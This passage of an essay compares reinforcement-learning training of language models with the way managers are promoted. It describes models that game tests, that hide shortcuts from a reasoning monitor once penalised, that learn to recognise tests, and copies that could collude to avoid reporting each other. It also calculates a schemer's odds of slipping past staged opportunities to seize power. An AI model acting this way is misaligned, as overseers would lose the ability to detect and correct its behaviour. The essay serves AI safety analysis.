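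The Price equation shows how different the two processes are. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version for reinforcement learning, in which the competitors are a model's possible responses:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \operatorname{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $T$ is the average amount of some trait in the responses, $s$ is the amount in one response, and $\omega$ is the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. A flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it, so for a trait like flattery the last term is zero and all the change comes from selection. If we instead treat the model as the candidate, it has no rivals, so the covariance is zero and all the change is in the last term, as it is when holding power changes a manager. Training is therefore both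 selection among responses and a change in the one model that writes them.

Soubki and colleagues tested how selection can spread a trait that is not part of the reward. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints such as "Another person suggested D," and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, or when training included no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect.

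They call this trait hitchhiking and compare it to an experiment with silver foxes. A Soviet geneticist bred the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. The comparison is a little loose, because floppy ears don't make a fox tame, while the model was rewarded for its shortcut, since following a hint that is usually right does produce correct answers.

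A simulation in the same paper is more like the case of the foxes. The simulated trait had no effect on reward, but it spread when it was more common among good responses and declined when it was less common among them. A tendency to seek influence could spread in this way if it often came with competence, but the experiments did not measure such a tendency. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers another way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

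### Models that compete for an audience

Sales, elections and social media reward whoever pleases an audience, much as a promotion contest rewards whoever impresses the board. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win such contests. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or posts about real news stories. Another AI system, playing 20 different people, chose the message it preferred from each pair. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. The table below covers a version of the training in which the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

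The trained models won between 50.5 and 57.5 percent of contests against their untrained versions. In one test with real people, they preferred Llama's trained sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. A separate AI system checked the messages for misconduct:

| Share of messages flagged | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
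| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The largest, which El and Zou report as a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, left Qwen with a lower rate than Llama had before any training.

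Winning and misconduct are also less closely linked than they first appear. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Qwen's sales pitches won barely more often than before, but misrepresentation in them rose by two-fifths. Competition for customers may not have caused that rise, since training a model on its own writing could also make it less accurate. Researchers could test this by training a model on messages picked at random and comparing it with the one trained to win customers.

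Still, the experiment fits the promotion models in one important way, because the simulated customers were in much the same position as a board that sees only results. They saw only the two pitches, not the product description, so they could not catch an invented detail. In one example, a trained model said that a watch case was silicone, which the description didn't mention.

Rewarded deception like this is not yet a lasting drive for influence. A model that makes up what a case is made of to sell it may do nothing to stay in use or avoid replacement. It may not even be lying in the ordinary sense, because models also make things up by mistake. Evidence of a lasting drive would be, for example, a model giving up sales to keep developers from retraining it, and doing something similar on tasks unrelated to selling.

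### Changing how the candidate thinks

Promotion leaves a person's way of thinking mostly intact, at least at first. In the German panel, people were not detectably more or less manipulative after they became managers. Training changes a model's reasoning, so developers can try to remove a bad tendency and keep the rest of the model, which no board can do with a manager.

Developers can also change whether a rewarded behavior counts as disobedience. Suppose training sometimes rewards an agent for gaming a test even though its instructions forbid it. The agent then learns that disobedience is rewarded. If developers can't fix the reward, they can change the instructions to permit gaming during training, so that an agent no longer receives less reward for being obedient. This technique, called inoculation prompting, would be odd in a firm, because a director who permitted cheating for a year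 could hardly expect employees to stop when he told them to.

The danger is that training changes only what the reward can detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

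If those signs are a fair measure of the total, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, but a careful reader of the reasoning could still have found almost two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end.

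In a comparable run where the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the penalized run.

An attempt was more likely to lose marks for a shortcut if the model disclosed it, so undisclosed shortcuts became more common. This could happen without the model wanting to hide anything. Jackall's managers also learned to conceal what they thought, but a manager who stops putting things in writing usually still knows what he is doing. We can't tell from these figures whether the model still worked out each shortcut internally or had come to take it by habit.

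The result also complicates a remedy that Soubki and colleagues suggest, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a detector finds an unwanted trait in a response. This should work if the detector recognises every form of the trait, but if it recognises only the obvious ones, the penalty may mostly remove evidence of the trait rather than the trait itself.

### Thousands of rounds

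A manager goes through perhaps five promotions, so a small advantage has little time to compound. Even a brief training run has far more rounds of selection. In the arithmetic experiment, each run made 100 updates and compared eight responses to each of 1,600 questions. If a pattern starts in one response per thousand and each update multiplies its odds by 1.01, it is still about as rare after five updates. After 500 it appears in 13 percent of responses, and after 1,000 in 95 percent.

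Luck also matters less in training because there are so many rounds. A mediocre manager may well become chief executive through luck, but a pattern that earns slightly less reward than its rivals is unlikely to stay lucky for a thousand updates. Training therefore selects for whatever earns the most reward more reliably than promotion does. This helps honest patterns if the reward is sound, but it also makes training more likely to find a flaw in the reward than a few ambitious managers would be to find one in their firm's bonus scheme.

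But an advantage doesn't always last. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic word problems and tracked features inside the network. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, but their activity levelled off after three to five updates, while the model's answers kept improving.

The training method itself gives one reason why selection can stop. It scores several attempts at the same task and judges each against the group:

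$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r$ is an attempt's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The algorithm makes an attempt more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt in the group earns the same reward, the algorithm sets $A$ to zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

However many rounds there are, selection by test score can favour a scheming pattern over an honest one only if the scheming pattern sometimes scores higher, which can happen when tests are faulty. If both patterns pass every test, the outcome depends mainly on what the model was like beforehand and how easily networks learn each pattern, which is why the dispute about counting matters.

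### Rivals and copies

Scoring each attempt against its group makes training resemble a promotion tournament and creates a similar reason for sabotage. Suppose three of eight attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each successful attempt has an $A$ of about 1.3. If one of them could make the other two fail, its $A$ would rise to about 2.6. Redwood Research points out that training would favour an attempt that managed this. Sabotage should be hard if developers keep the attempts separate, whereas managers competing for a post usually work in the same building.

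Human organizations also restrain power-seekers through rivals who want the same posts. Copies of one AI model share all their dispositions, but they can still have opposed interests, as two greedy people do when they want the same money. A reward-seeker cares about the reward for its own current task. If developers ask one copy to watch another, and reward the watcher for each offence it reports, Redwood Research expects the watcher to turn the other copy in.

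Schemers are different if they share a long-term goal, since any copy's success then serves them all. Influence-seekers fall somewhere between. An influence-seeker monitoring another copy might not report it, because developers could respond by withdrawing the whole model, including the monitor. It is harder for a human faction to be this united, and even members of the same Chinese faction compete for promotion.

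Rivalry between reward-seekers could also fail as a safeguard. A watcher has no reason to report an offence too subtle for developers to recognise, because the report would earn it no reward. A copy that planned to seize control of the reward could promise the watcher a share. The watcher would have to trust the copy to keep its promise, but a system in full control of the reward could do so while giving up very little.

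Motives can also spread between copies of a model after release. Redwood Research worries that one copy might take up an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because somebody gave it an ambitious task, and pass that goal to other copies through shared memory. Something like this seems to have happened with the chatbot Grok, which called itself MechaHitler for a period on the social network X. Grok took on a persona rather than a plan, but the episode shows that developers can't assume a model's character will stay the same after release, just as a firm can't assume a new director won't change after being hired.

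### Repeated tests

Developers can put a model through the same crisis a thousand times to see how often it lies, and they can make sure it remembers nothing from one trial to the next. A board can't do this with a candidate. Developers may also learn to examine the computations inside the model, which would be harder to fake than its answers. This is probably the largest advantage developers have over employers, provided the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

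Some models already reason about who might be watching. Apollo Research has published extracts from one model's reasoning during tests. In a coding task that it could not complete honestly, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch what it planned to do. In another task, where it was instructed not to write code, it reasoned that a monitor could see if it did, and decided to obey.

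Training can make this worse. If developers keep finding bad behaviour and train against something close to their own tests, the model may learn to recognise tests rather than to behave well. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Redwood Research says a company in a race must then choose between releasing a model with visible faults, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind. A board that rejects its favourite candidate can usually find another, but a new model will not help a company if the same training keeps producing the same faults.

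Tests also measure only what developers can check. A reward-seeker might write safety research that looks thorough but contains mistakes nobody will find for years. Redwood Research considers this perhaps the biggest drawback of reward-seekers. The problem can arise without any attempt to gain power, and it resembles the problem of the managers who move on before anyone discovers their errors.

A schemer, however, has to recognise nearly every test, because developers need to fool it only once. Suppose it faces 500 staged opportunities to seize power and mistakes one in a hundred for real. Its chance of getting through all of them undetected is less than 1 percent. If it mistakes only one in 10,000, the chance is 95 percent. It could protect itself by acting only when it was almost certain that an opportunity was real, but it would then pass up most of the real ones.
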